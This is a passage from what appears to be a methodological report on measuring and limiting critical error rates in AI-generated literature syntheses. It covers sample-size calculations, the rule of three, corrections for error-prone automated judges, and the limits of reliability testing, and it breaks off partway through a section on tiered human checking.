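| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
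| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Setting it to zero reduced the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%, but many chat products don't let users change it.

Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries of the full articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. They describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. For Llama 3.3, the odds ratio compared with the original abstracts was 39, although the rates were 89% and 20%, a ratio of only about four and a half.

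The study recommends Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This evidence is weak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest version tested, which generalized in 40% of its summaries. ChatGPT-4.5, which the study counts among the models that did differ, generalized in 41%. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude and 0.047 for ChatGPT, and neither met the study's corrected threshold of 0.025.

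These percentages are not rates of critical errors. In the detailed results for the four older models, the number of summaries that went beyond the original always equals the number that changed past tense to present. One abstract reported that drinking coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and its summary said coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Few decisions would depend on that change. With the simple prompt, these models turned a description into a recommendation in only 1.5–3% of summaries.

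Other examples are more serious. One trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. There is nothing about safety in the conclusion it was summarizing, so adding "safe" could be a critical error for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug.

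Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified, and they tested their newest models in March 2025. But their summaries and coding are public, so specialists could sort a random sample of the overgeneralized summaries by severity to show how often the overgeneralizations matter.

### Errors per claim and errors per synthesis

An error rate also depends on whether the tester counts claims or whole syntheses. If 0.1% of claims contain a critical error and the errors are independent, about 3% of 30-claim syntheses contain at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰). The next table repeats the calculation for the average conclusion lengths of DR Tulu (16 claims), o3-deep-research (30) and GPT-5.1 (53) in the clean-room test.

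| Claims with a critical error | Affected syntheses, 16 claims | 30 claims | 53 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 26% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.30% | 0.53% |

For 99% of its 30-claim syntheses to be free of critical errors, a system could make only about one such error per 3,000 claims, assuming errors occur independently. If errors cluster, the same error rate affects fewer syntheses. For example, a rate that would otherwise put critical errors in 3% of syntheses would affect only 1.5% if each affected synthesis contained exactly two.

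Claim rates also don't count omissions, such as a dangerous side effect the synthesis never mentions. Testers need to count these separately, either per synthesis or as a share of the harms the experts reported.

For a widely used product, the total number of errors matters too. Jung and colleagues note that OpenEvidence reports more than 200 million consultations. If each produced one answer and one answer in 1,000 contained a critical error, more than 200,000 answers would contain one.

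### What evidence-synthesis bodies ask for

The main organisations that publish systematic reviews in health, social policy and the environment have not agreed on an acceptable rate of critical errors. In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence jointly issued *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). It allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. Authors remain responsible for the result, must keep human oversight, and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements.

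The statement sets no numerical error limit. Flemyng and colleagues instead ask authors to consider who will use the review, what for, and how much risk of an error in the conclusions they can tolerate. As an example of AI reducing risk, they describe rapid reviews, where one person often screens the abstracts alone and an AI system could act as the second screener.

The statement supports RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three guidance papers for reviewers, developers and publishers. According to Flemyng, RAISE currently recommends using tools based on language models only if reviewers check the output or validate the tool within their own review. She lists reasons to reject a tool, such as performance claims that rest entirely on the developer's own studies, but says there is no agreement on what performance is "good enough". Farhad Shokraneh, a specialist in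 systematic reviews, told The New Republic that the guidance covers what people should do but not how to do it.

In August 2024, NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments, published *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*. NICE tells organisations that submit evidence to report the risks they identified in using AI and what they did about them. The paragraphs on reporting these risks do not specify an error rate either.

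The closest thing to a shared standard is 95% recall in screening, which developers often use as a target when they report how much reading their software saves. This convention doesn't account for how much the missed studies matter to the conclusion. In the randomized trial of volunteer screeners, people working alone reached 87% recall, which is below the target, while pairs reached 97%.

CESAR uses numerical limits only to decide which tools to keep testing. Flemyng gives two limits for each measure. CESAR drops a tool if its observed result is worse than the first limit, or if the better end of its 95% confidence interval is worse than the second.

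| Measure | Limit for the observed result | Limit for the optimistic end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of screening | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity of full-text screening | 50% | 60% |
| Sensitivity of data extraction | 92% | 97% |
| Major errors in data extraction | 3% | 2% |

For errors, the optimistic end of the interval is the lower one, but Flemyng's table labels the whole column "upper limit". A tool that made 5 major errors in 250 values would have an error rate of 2%, with an interval from roughly 1% to 5%. It would stay in the study if CESAR uses the lower end, but not if CESAR uses the upper end. Flemyng's explanation of the rule suggests the lower end. If that is right, a tool can stay in the study without having shown that its error rate is below 2%. Showing that would take a much larger test.

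### A fixed ceiling

Without an agreed limit, testers have to choose their own. The simplest choice is a fixed ceiling, such as at most one critical error per 1,000 claims. Developers know the requirement in advance, and outsiders can check whether a system meets it. The result also doesn't depend on how careful a particular group of human reviewers was, and the limit doesn't loosen when human standards slip.

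However, the evidence for this number may be weak. According to Gartlehner's slides, CESAR based its screening limits on a survey of what users expect. Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, reports that the survey had 92 respondents, some of whom were confused about what precision and recall meant. Respondents expected about 95% accuracy in data extraction, but they supported AI only if its errors did not affect a review's findings or conclusions. These expectations are hard to reconcile, because in a review of 20 trials with nine data points each, 95% accuracy would leave about nine of the 180 values wrong, and some of those could easily affect a conclusion.

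A ceiling can also exclude a system that would improve on current practice. Suppose human reviewers make critical errors in 3% of claims, an AI system makes them in 1.5%, and the ceiling is 1%. If the tester rejects the system and readers go back to the human reviews, they will see twice as many critical errors as they would have with the AI system.

### No worse than the human process

A tester can avoid this problem by requiring the AI system to perform no more than a set margin worse than human reviewers. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. It needs a human comparison group, such as the human-only extraction that Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared with AI-assisted extraction in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, reports that they ran the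 comparison inside six ongoing reviews with blinded adjudicators.

Suppose both the AI system and the humans make errors in 3% of claims, and the tester accepts a margin of one percentage point. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of passing a system that is really a full point worse (a one-sided 5% test). If the two rates are truly equal, the system should have an 80% chance of passing (80% power). The number of claims needed in each group is

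n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01²

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution, for the 5% and the 80% respectively. The squared term is 6.18, and the two error rates contribute 0.0582, so n is about 3,600. At six minutes per claim, one specialist would need about 720 hours to label both groups. Small changes in the assumptions can change n substantially.

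| Human error rate | AI error rate | Margin in percentage points | Claims per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 1 | 3,600 |
| 3% | 3% | 0.5 | 14,400 |
| 3% | 2% | 1 | 750 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 49,000 |

The formula assumes that claims are independent, but claims from the same synthesis tend to be right or wrong together. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per synthesis and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 30 claims per synthesis and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.45, which raises the requirement from 3,600 to about 8,800 claims per group, or roughly 290 syntheses.

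Data extraction can need a smaller sample because the AI system and the experts can extract the same values. If each is wrong on 3% of values and both are wrong on 1%, exactly one of them is wrong on 4%. The formula for paired data then gives 6.18 × 0.04 / 0.01², or about 2,500 values. Free-text syntheses can't be paired this way because the AI system and the experts make different claims.

The main argument for this method is that it compares the AI system with what readers would otherwise use. But the meaning of the result depends on how well the human group performs, and the researchers in otto-SR's comparison missed 18% of eligible studies in screening. The margin also has to suit the error rate. A margin of one percentage point allows a third more errors when the rate is 3%, but eleven times as many when it is 0.1%.

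Quality can also decline over repeated tests. If a developer compares each new version with the previous one and allows a one-point margin each time, the error rate could rise by almost five points over five versions without any version failing. Comparing every version with the same human standard prevents this.

A more serious objection is that two methods with the same error rate can cause different amounts of harm. Fifty human teams writing one review each will make many different mistakes, and a reader who consults several of the reviews may notice that they conflict. An AI system that misunderstands a type of trial may make the same mistake in all 50 reviews, so they will appear to confirm one another.

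### A limit based on costs

The third method works out the limit from what errors cost. Checking a claim is worthwhile if the errors it prevents cost more than the check. The highest error rate at which it makes sense to skip the check is

cost of checking a claim / (share of errors the check finds × cost of an error)

Suppose checking a claim costs £10 and finds 80% of errors. If a critical error leads to £50,000 of unnecessary treatment on average, the highest acceptable rate of critical errors is 10 / (0.8 × 50,000), or one in 4,000 claims. If a major error wastes £200 of a reader's time, the highest acceptable rate of major errors is one in 16 claims.

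Delay can also cause harm. Suppose a synthesis recommends a new treatment that would prevent two hospital admissions a week if it works, and experts need four weeks to check the synthesis. If the synthesis is right, waiting causes eight admissions. If it is wrong, acting at once causes 100. Assuming the experts would catch the error, waiting is better only if the chance that the synthesis is wrong is above 8/108, or about 7%. If the treatment would prevent 50 admissions a week, as in an epidemic, the threshold would rise to 67%.

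Unlike the other two methods, this one gives a reason for the acceptable rate and allows stricter limits where errors do more damage. Covidence, which sells software for systematic reviews, describes a simpler version in *How we evaluate AI models for evidence synthesis*. The company sets the minimum performance of an AI feature according to the impact of an error and the amount of human oversight.

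But the costs are often little better than guesses. If the critical error in the example could cost from £5,000 to £500,000, the limit could be anywhere from one in 400 claims to one in 40,000. The people who estimate the costs may also not bear them. A developer pays for checking, while patients suffer from the errors, so a developer who chooses the figures has a reason to set the cost of an error too low.

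For critical errors, a fixed maximum rate based on a cautious estimate of the harm they cause is probably best, because a patient who receives the wrong treatment is harmed even if human reviewers make such errors just as often. For major and minor errors, a margin relative to the human error rate is more suitable. These errors are common enough that a few thousand claims per group are sufficient to compare the rates, and readers would be no worse off with an AI system that makes about as many of them as a careful review team.

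## Measuring critical error rates close to zero

A cautious limit for critical errors, the ones that could change a decision, might be one in 1,000 claims or lower. Finding no critical errors in 200 claims can't show that a system meets this limit, because a system with five times that error rate would still have a 37% chance of getting the same result. A tester therefore needs either thousands of expert checks or a way to learn more from each one.

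### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes critical errors in a share p of its claims, and experts check n claims chosen at random. If errors are independent, the chance that the experts find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. At any higher error rate, a flawless result would occur less than 5% of the time.

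Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this bound in 1983. The bound applies in medicine to complications that haven't yet occurred. If a surgeon's first 100 patients have no serious complications, the risk could still be as high as 3%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 article in which Eypasch and colleagues urged researchers to report such bounds.

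The next table gives the number of error-free checks needed for three limits. Expert time is calculated at six minutes per claim, the figure Jung and colleagues reported for SciConBench.

| Limit on the critical error rate | Error-free checks needed | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 30 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3,000 hours |

If the tester counts whole syntheses instead of claims, a flawless run on SciConBench's 268 test questions would give an upper bound of 1.1% on the critical error rate, or about one synthesis in 90.

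The test needs many more checks if the experts find even one error. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 checks with one error, 6,300 with two and 7,800 with three. At 90% confidence the rule becomes 2.3/n, so for 300 error-free checks *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives a bound of 0.8%, compared with 1% at 95% confidence.

Good systems often fail a test that allows no errors. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that when the limit is 1%, a process with a true error rate of 0.5% passes such a test only about 22% of the time. A system with a true error rate of 0.05% has the same chance of passing when the limit is 0.1%. To raise that chance to 80%, the tester would have to check about 19,400 claims and allow up to 12 errors.

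Kaur looks at how much a flawless test result should change a tester's estimate of the error rate. Suppose a tester thinks a system's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. After 520 harmless answers, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. Kaur also points out that the test questions must represent real use, and that if they don't, adding more of the same kind won't fix the problem.

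### Claims that go wrong together

The rule of three assumes that errors are independent, but a system that misreads a key trial may get several claims in the same synthesis wrong. The correction factor used for comparing error rates, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, also gives a rough adjustment here. With m = 20 claims per synthesis and a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between their errors, the factor is 2.9. Showing a rate below 0.1% then takes about 8,700 error-free claims, or 870 hours of expert time.

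Checking fewer claims from each synthesis reduces the factor.

| Claims checked per synthesis | Factor | Claims needed | Syntheses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 4,200 | 840 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 8,700 | 430 |

Checking one claim per synthesis needs the fewest claims, but experts would have to become familiar with 3,000 different reviews, so each check would probably take more than six minutes. There may also be too few suitable questions, since only 268 of the reviews in SciConBench were recent enough for its main test.

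A test with no critical errors also provides no information about ρ, because there are no errors to compare. The tester can estimate ρ from more common errors, such as major ones, if these cluster in the same way. Without an estimate, the upper bound on the critical error rate could fall anywhere in a wide range. Suppose a system writes one synthesis for each of 268 questions, with 8,000 claims in total, and experts find no critical errors. The upper bound is 0.04% if the claims are independent, but 1.1% if all the claims in a synthesis are right or wrong together, because there are then only 268 independent checks.

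*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a similar choice in a test of an automated evaluator. The evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components, which gave an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under different conditions gave 54 units and a bound of 5.4%. The study based its verdict on the 20 components and reported the finer count only as a description. It also states that the bound does not cover kinds of component missing from the test. Likewise, if a test of AI syntheses contains no questions about children, for example, its bound does not cover such questions.

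### Judges that make mistakes

An automated judge would reduce the 300 hours to almost nothing, but its false alarms can outnumber the errors it finds. Suppose a judge detects 90% of critical errors (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of other claims (its specificity). The table shows its expected results on 100,000 claims with a true error rate of 0.1%.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
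|---|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No critical error | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 1.1% of claims, eleven times the true error rate, and 92% of its flags are false.

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical testing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. The share of claims flagged consists of detected errors and false alarms:

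share flagged = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

Solving this for the error rate gives

error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00089 / 0.89, which is exactly 0.1%.

However, the tester has to estimate the judge's specificity from expert-labelled claims. An estimate of 99.1% instead of 99.0% would double the corrected error rate to 0.2%, and an estimate of 98.9% would make it negative. To know the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, the tester would need expert labels for about 38,000 correct claims, nearly 13 times as many as a direct test of the system requires.

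*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is for a judge little better than chance. Here the denominator is large enough, at 0.89, but the numerator causes instability because it is the small difference between a flag rate of 1.089% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Researchers have run into this problem at higher error rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge of AI recommendations. For one set, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the judge's specificity was 91/94, so the correction works only if the judge flags at least 3.2% of cases. Below that, the study sets the rate to zero. If a tester did the same with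 critical errors, a "0%" could simply mean that the judge was too inaccurate to measure them.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, include this uncertainty in a pass-or-fail test. For an error limit L, a judge with sensitivity s and a false-alarm rate f (1 minus its specificity), the system passes if the share of claims flagged is below

f + (s − f)L − 1.645 × √[A(1 − A)/N + L²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − L)²f(1 − f)/n₀]

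A is f + (s − f)L, the share of claims the judge would flag if the system were exactly at the limit. N is the number of claims the judge checks, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wrong and correct claims that experts labelled to measure the judge. The factor 1.645 keeps the chance of passing a system at the limit at about 5%.

Suppose the judge in the example checks 100,000 new claims after experts have labelled 100 wrong claims and 1,000 correct ones for it. With an error limit of 0.1%, the system passes if the judge flags less than 0.57% of claims. But the judge flags about 1% of claims even when none are wrong, so a perfect system would fail. Experts would have to label more than 50,000 correct claims to give a perfect system a roughly even chance of passing. Feng and colleagues show that their test can beat direct checking by experts, but their main illustration uses an error limit of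 25%, where a 1% false-alarm rate matters much less.

Almost all the uncertainty in this example comes from the false-alarm rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing expert labels between wrong and correct claims to make the final interval as narrow as possible. When errors are very rare, nearly all the labels should go to correct claims. The labelling form in the recommender study showed the judge's verdict, which can make people more likely to agree with it and make the judge look more accurate than it is.

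### Sampling risky claims more heavily

Experts can check the judge's flags themselves, so that false alarms no longer count as errors. As when measuring a judge's detection rate, the tester samples the flagged claims more heavily and weights each group's results by its size:

overall error rate = Σ (group's share of all claims × error rate in the group's sample)

Suppose the experts can check 2,995 of the 100,000 claims in the example. A simple random sample of that size would contain about three errors, and finding three would give an upper bound of 0.26%. If the experts instead check all 1,089 flagged claims and 1,906 unflagged ones, they find 90 errors among the flagged claims and most likely none among the others. The flagged claims contribute 0.09% to the overall error rate. By the rule of three, the unflagged claims could contribute up to 0.16%, so the overall upper bound is 0.25%.

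The bound has hardly improved, because 99% of the claims are still in the unflagged group. The main advantage is that the experts have found 90 errors instead of 3, which gives developers much more to learn from. The method also works with an inaccurate judge, as long as the experts sample at random within each group.

To lower the bound on the error rate without adding checks, the tester needs a large group of claims that cannot contain critical errors. General background, such as how common insomnia is, might qualify. If half of all claims belonged to this group, the tester would need only half as many checks for the same bound. But if the group contains critical errors, the experts will never find them, so it is safer to check a small sample of it.

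### Combining automated and expert labels

Prediction-powered inference uses expert labels to correct the judge's labels on a much larger set. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a formula that, with each label equal to 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, amounts to

estimate = λ × (share the judge flags in the large set) + average of (expert label − λ × judge label) in the small set

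The tester chooses λ, which determines how much the judge's labels count. Suppose λ = 1 and the judge flags 1.1% of 100,000 claims. Among 3,000 other claims with expert labels, the judge flags 33, or 1.1%, and the experts find 3 errors, or 0.1%. The estimate is 1.1% + (0.1% − 1.1%) = 0.1%. For any fixed λ, this estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, as long as both sets are random samples of the same kind of claims.

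With the best choice of λ and a very large automated set, using the judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. The table shows this reduction for judges with a sensitivity of 90%.

| True error rate | Judge's specificity | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 80% |
| 1% | 99% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 7% |
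| 0.1% | 99.99% | 81% |

So a judge can save most of the work for common errors but almost none for errors that occur in one claim in 1,000, unless its false alarms are also extremely rare. In the third row, the best λ is only about 0.08. With λ = 1, the variance of the estimate would be about ten times as large as with expert labels alone.

Testers can predict the saving before they pay for labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software and sample-size formulas, which reduce to the ordinary ones when the judge is uninformative. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines the method with sampling by group and reports considerably better estimates. This could help if the judge is more reliable on some kinds of claim than on others.

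These methods often use the normal distribution to calculate confidence intervals, which can be badly wrong when the experts find few or no errors. In that case, the rule of three or an exact binomial interval, based on the expert labels alone, is safer.

### Planting errors to test the experts

The rule of three assumes that experts notice every critical error in the claims they check. Planted errors, added to correct claims as in a test of an automated judge, can show whether this is true. The share of planted errors that the experts find is an estimate of their detection rate, and the upper bound becomes

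3 / (number of claims checked × detection rate)

Suppose experts check 3,000 of the system's own claims plus 100 with planted errors. They find 80 of the planted errors and no others, so the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. The true detection rate could be as low as 72%, which would raise the bound to 0.14%. If the experts had also found 4 of the system's own errors, the best estimate of the total among the 3,000 claims would be 4/0.8, or 5.

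Natural errors are often harder to find than planted ones. If the experts find 80% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones, the true bound is 0.25%. Testers can make planted errors more realistic by copying mistakes that AI systems made in earlier tests. Experts may also read more carefully if they know some errors are planted, so the detection rate may not apply to their ordinary work. After the test, testers must remove all planted errors, because an altered claim about a drug could harm someone if it reached a reader.

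### Comparing two checkers

Two people who check the same claims separately can also reveal how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The second person found 8 of the first person's 12, which suggests a detection rate of two thirds. If the 10 errors they found are two thirds of the total, there are 15 in all:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

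Together the checkers found 14 different errors (12 + 10 − 8), so they probably missed one. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. They catch and mark some animals, then count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

The calculation assumes that the checkers find errors independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this assumption fails for computer programs. Engineers had hoped that several teams writing the same program separately would make different mistakes. Experiments showed that the programs failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

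Some errors in a synthesis are also harder to find than others. Suppose there are 12 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and each checker finds 80% of the easy errors but only 10% of the hard ones. On average, each finds about 12 errors and they share about 8, so the formula gives an estimate of about 17 errors when there are 32. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. Pairing checkers with different strengths, such as a statistician and a doctor, should reduce the underestimate.

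If neither checker finds any errors, the formula gives 0/0. For a nearly flawless system, the method is more useful for measuring how well the checkers detect errors that occur more often, such as major ones.

### Stopping a test early

If the rule is to pass only a flawless system, a tester can stop at the first critical error instead of finishing all 2,995 checks. This saves time without making it easier for a bad system to pass. For a system that makes critical errors in 1% of claims, the first error appears after 100 claims on average, or 10 hours of work.

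Restarting the test after an error makes it easier to pass. A system with an error rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 claims without an error. If the tester discards each failed attempt and tries again, the system has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. A tester who wants to allow three attempts can divide the 5% equally among them, but each attempt then has to include about 4,100 error-free claims instead of 2,995.

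*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound on the probability that the next case will show a type of failure not yet seen in the test. The bound stays valid no matter when the tester decides to stop. A simple estimate of this probability is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If six types have each appeared once in 3,000 claims, the estimate is about 0.2%. Some of the new types could be critical, so a tester who keeps finding new kinds of minor and major errors has a good reason to continue.

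### Extrapolating from the worst questions

When experts cannot check enough claims, a tester can try to predict rare failures from the questions most likely to cause errors. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and it might work with syntheses.

1. Choose a random set of questions and have the system answer each one many times.
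2. Calculate the share of answers to each question that contain a critical error. For most questions this will be close to zero.
3. Rank the questions by this share and take the ten worst.
4. Convert each share p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of each question's rank as a fraction of all questions.
5. Extend the line to estimate how bad the worst question would be in a much larger set.

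A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the share of answers with a critical error is 1% for the worst question in 100 and 5% for the worst in 1,000. The natural logarithms of these shares are −4.6 and −3.0, so a tenfold increase in the number of questions shrank the logarithm to 65% of its size. If the pattern continues, the next two logarithms are −1.95 and −1.27, which correspond to critical errors in about 14% of answers for the worst question in 10,000 and about 28% for the worst in 100,000.

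When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. A tenfold error could easily change the conclusion about whether a system meets its limit. Their method gives no margin of error for each forecast, and its results depend heavily on which questions happen to be among the ten worst. It also assumes that future questions resemble those in the test and that the sample is large enough to reveal the pattern among the worst ones.

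The main obstacle for syntheses is labelling the answers. Jones and colleagues mostly used the model's own probability of producing a particular text, which a computer can calculate directly. The probability of a critical error can't be calculated this way. Answering 1,000 questions 100 times each produces 100,000 syntheses, so an automated judge would have to label them, and its false alarms could determine which ten questions appear worst. Experts could check the answers to those ten, but they would not see questions whose errors the judge had missed.

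The forecast is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for errors than for showing that a system is safe. If it predicts frequent errors on questions about drug interactions, for example, the tester can write more of those questions and check the answers directly.

### Why testing has a limit

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered systems, such as aircraft controls, whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission may have to be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

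Some engineers hoped to avoid this by extrapolating from the improvement that follows each repair. Butler and Finelli tried the method on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. Extending the trend, they calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft standard, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

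Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should believe after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only a 50% chance of another 1,000 without one. Similarly, if 3,000 claims in AI syntheses contained no critical errors, there would be a 50% chance that the next 3,000 also contained none, and a 10% chance that the next 27,000 did not.

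They also considered whether other evidence could fill the gap, such as the developer's record. If all of a developer's previous n products met the standard, their formula gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. After ten successes this is 92%, which leaves a considerable risk of failure. They found that combining good test results with a good record helps, but not dramatically.

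The limits discussed for AI syntheses are much less strict than one in a billion. Showing a critical error rate below 0.01% of claims would take about 3,000 hours of expert work, which is expensive but possible for a large company. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 300,000 hours, or more than 160 years of full-time work by one person. A product with millions of users might need a rate that low to avoid harming some of them, but no developer could demonstrate it by having experts check claims.

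Others have replied that the argument doesn't apply to every system. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that testers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli themselves made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. For a system with one input a month, tests lasting a tenth of a second each could reach the aircraft standard in about 16 days. They add that somebody must also decide whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. This makes the exception hard to apply to AI literature synthesis, because a system can answer thousands of questions overnight, but experts must then check the answers, which takes nearly all of the expert time.

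In a 2011 article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common belief that their earlier work had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing is feasible. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, which made it more important to ask whether the method for deciding which outputs are correct is reliable. For AI syntheses, that method is the expert reference or the judge, and errors in either limit what comparisons can show, however many are made.

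Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability should come with a formal statement of confidence in it. Suppose a tester is 95% sure that a system's critical error rate is below 0.1% but knows nothing about how high the rate might be otherwise. In the worst case, if the rate is not below 0.1%, the system gets every claim wrong, so the chance that the next claim is wrong could be as high as 5.1%. Real tests usually rule out an error rate that high, but reporting the 0.1% without the 95% would leave out most of the risk.

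Some engineers respond by rejecting numerical reliability targets for software and relying on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, because good practice does not guarantee a reliable product and there was little hard evidence of how much it helps. If the evidence supports only a weak claim, they think it is useful to know that before the system is used.

### After a model update

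A test result applies to the version that the experts checked. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small repair to a program can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the program could become. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Replacing the language model in an AI system is a much bigger change than fixing a bug. New search tools or instructions can also change the system's answers, even if the model stays the same.

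For critical errors, the cautious choice is to give the previous version's results no credit, because Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. If the tester counted each error-free claim from the previous version as a fifth of a new one, 2,995 old claims would be worth 599, and 2,396 new checks would complete the test. But there is no good basis for choosing a fifth instead of a half or zero.

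Experts don't need to recheck a claim if the new version repeats it in the same words and context when answering the same question, unless the evidence has changed. If 40% of claims were repeated this way, a test of 2,995 claims would need only about 1,800 new checks. However, the tester can reuse questions only if the developer hasn't used them to improve the system. Otherwise, a flawless result may show only that the developer fixed the errors found last time.

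*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that the judge sensitivity and specificity used in the Rogan–Gladen correction can also, in principle, be reused for a different model if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both models' texts. This condition is very strict when errors are rare. If a new writing style reduced the judge's specificity from 99% to 98.9%, it would add as many false alarms as there are critical errors to count.

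Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. If a developer tests ten versions, each with an error rate exactly at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The developer should report every version tested, including those that failed.

If the system is updated every two months, full tests at the 0.1% limit would take 1,800 hours a year, about one specialist's full-time work. A smaller test of 299 claims takes 30 hours and would almost certainly detect a rise in the critical error rate to 2%. But a system whose rate had risen from 0.1% to 0.3% would still have a 41% chance of passing with no errors.

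## Matching human checking to the stakes of each claim

A system that passes a test allowing at most one critical error per 1,000 claims can still show readers a few such errors. A team that relies on its syntheses therefore needs people to check them, but two experts who each spent six minutes per claim would need 200 hours in total to check 1,000 claims. Tiered checking puts most of that effort into the claims whose errors would do the most damage.

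### How tiered checking works

Al Kalbani and colleagues advise researchers to treat an AI synthesis as a list of claims to verify rather than as a draft. A team can work through the list as follows.

1. Split the synthesis into claims. Add a line for each harm or group of patients that readers would expect it to cover, because otherwise nobody will check for omissions.
2. Rate what would happen if each claim were wrong, using the critical, major and minor classes.
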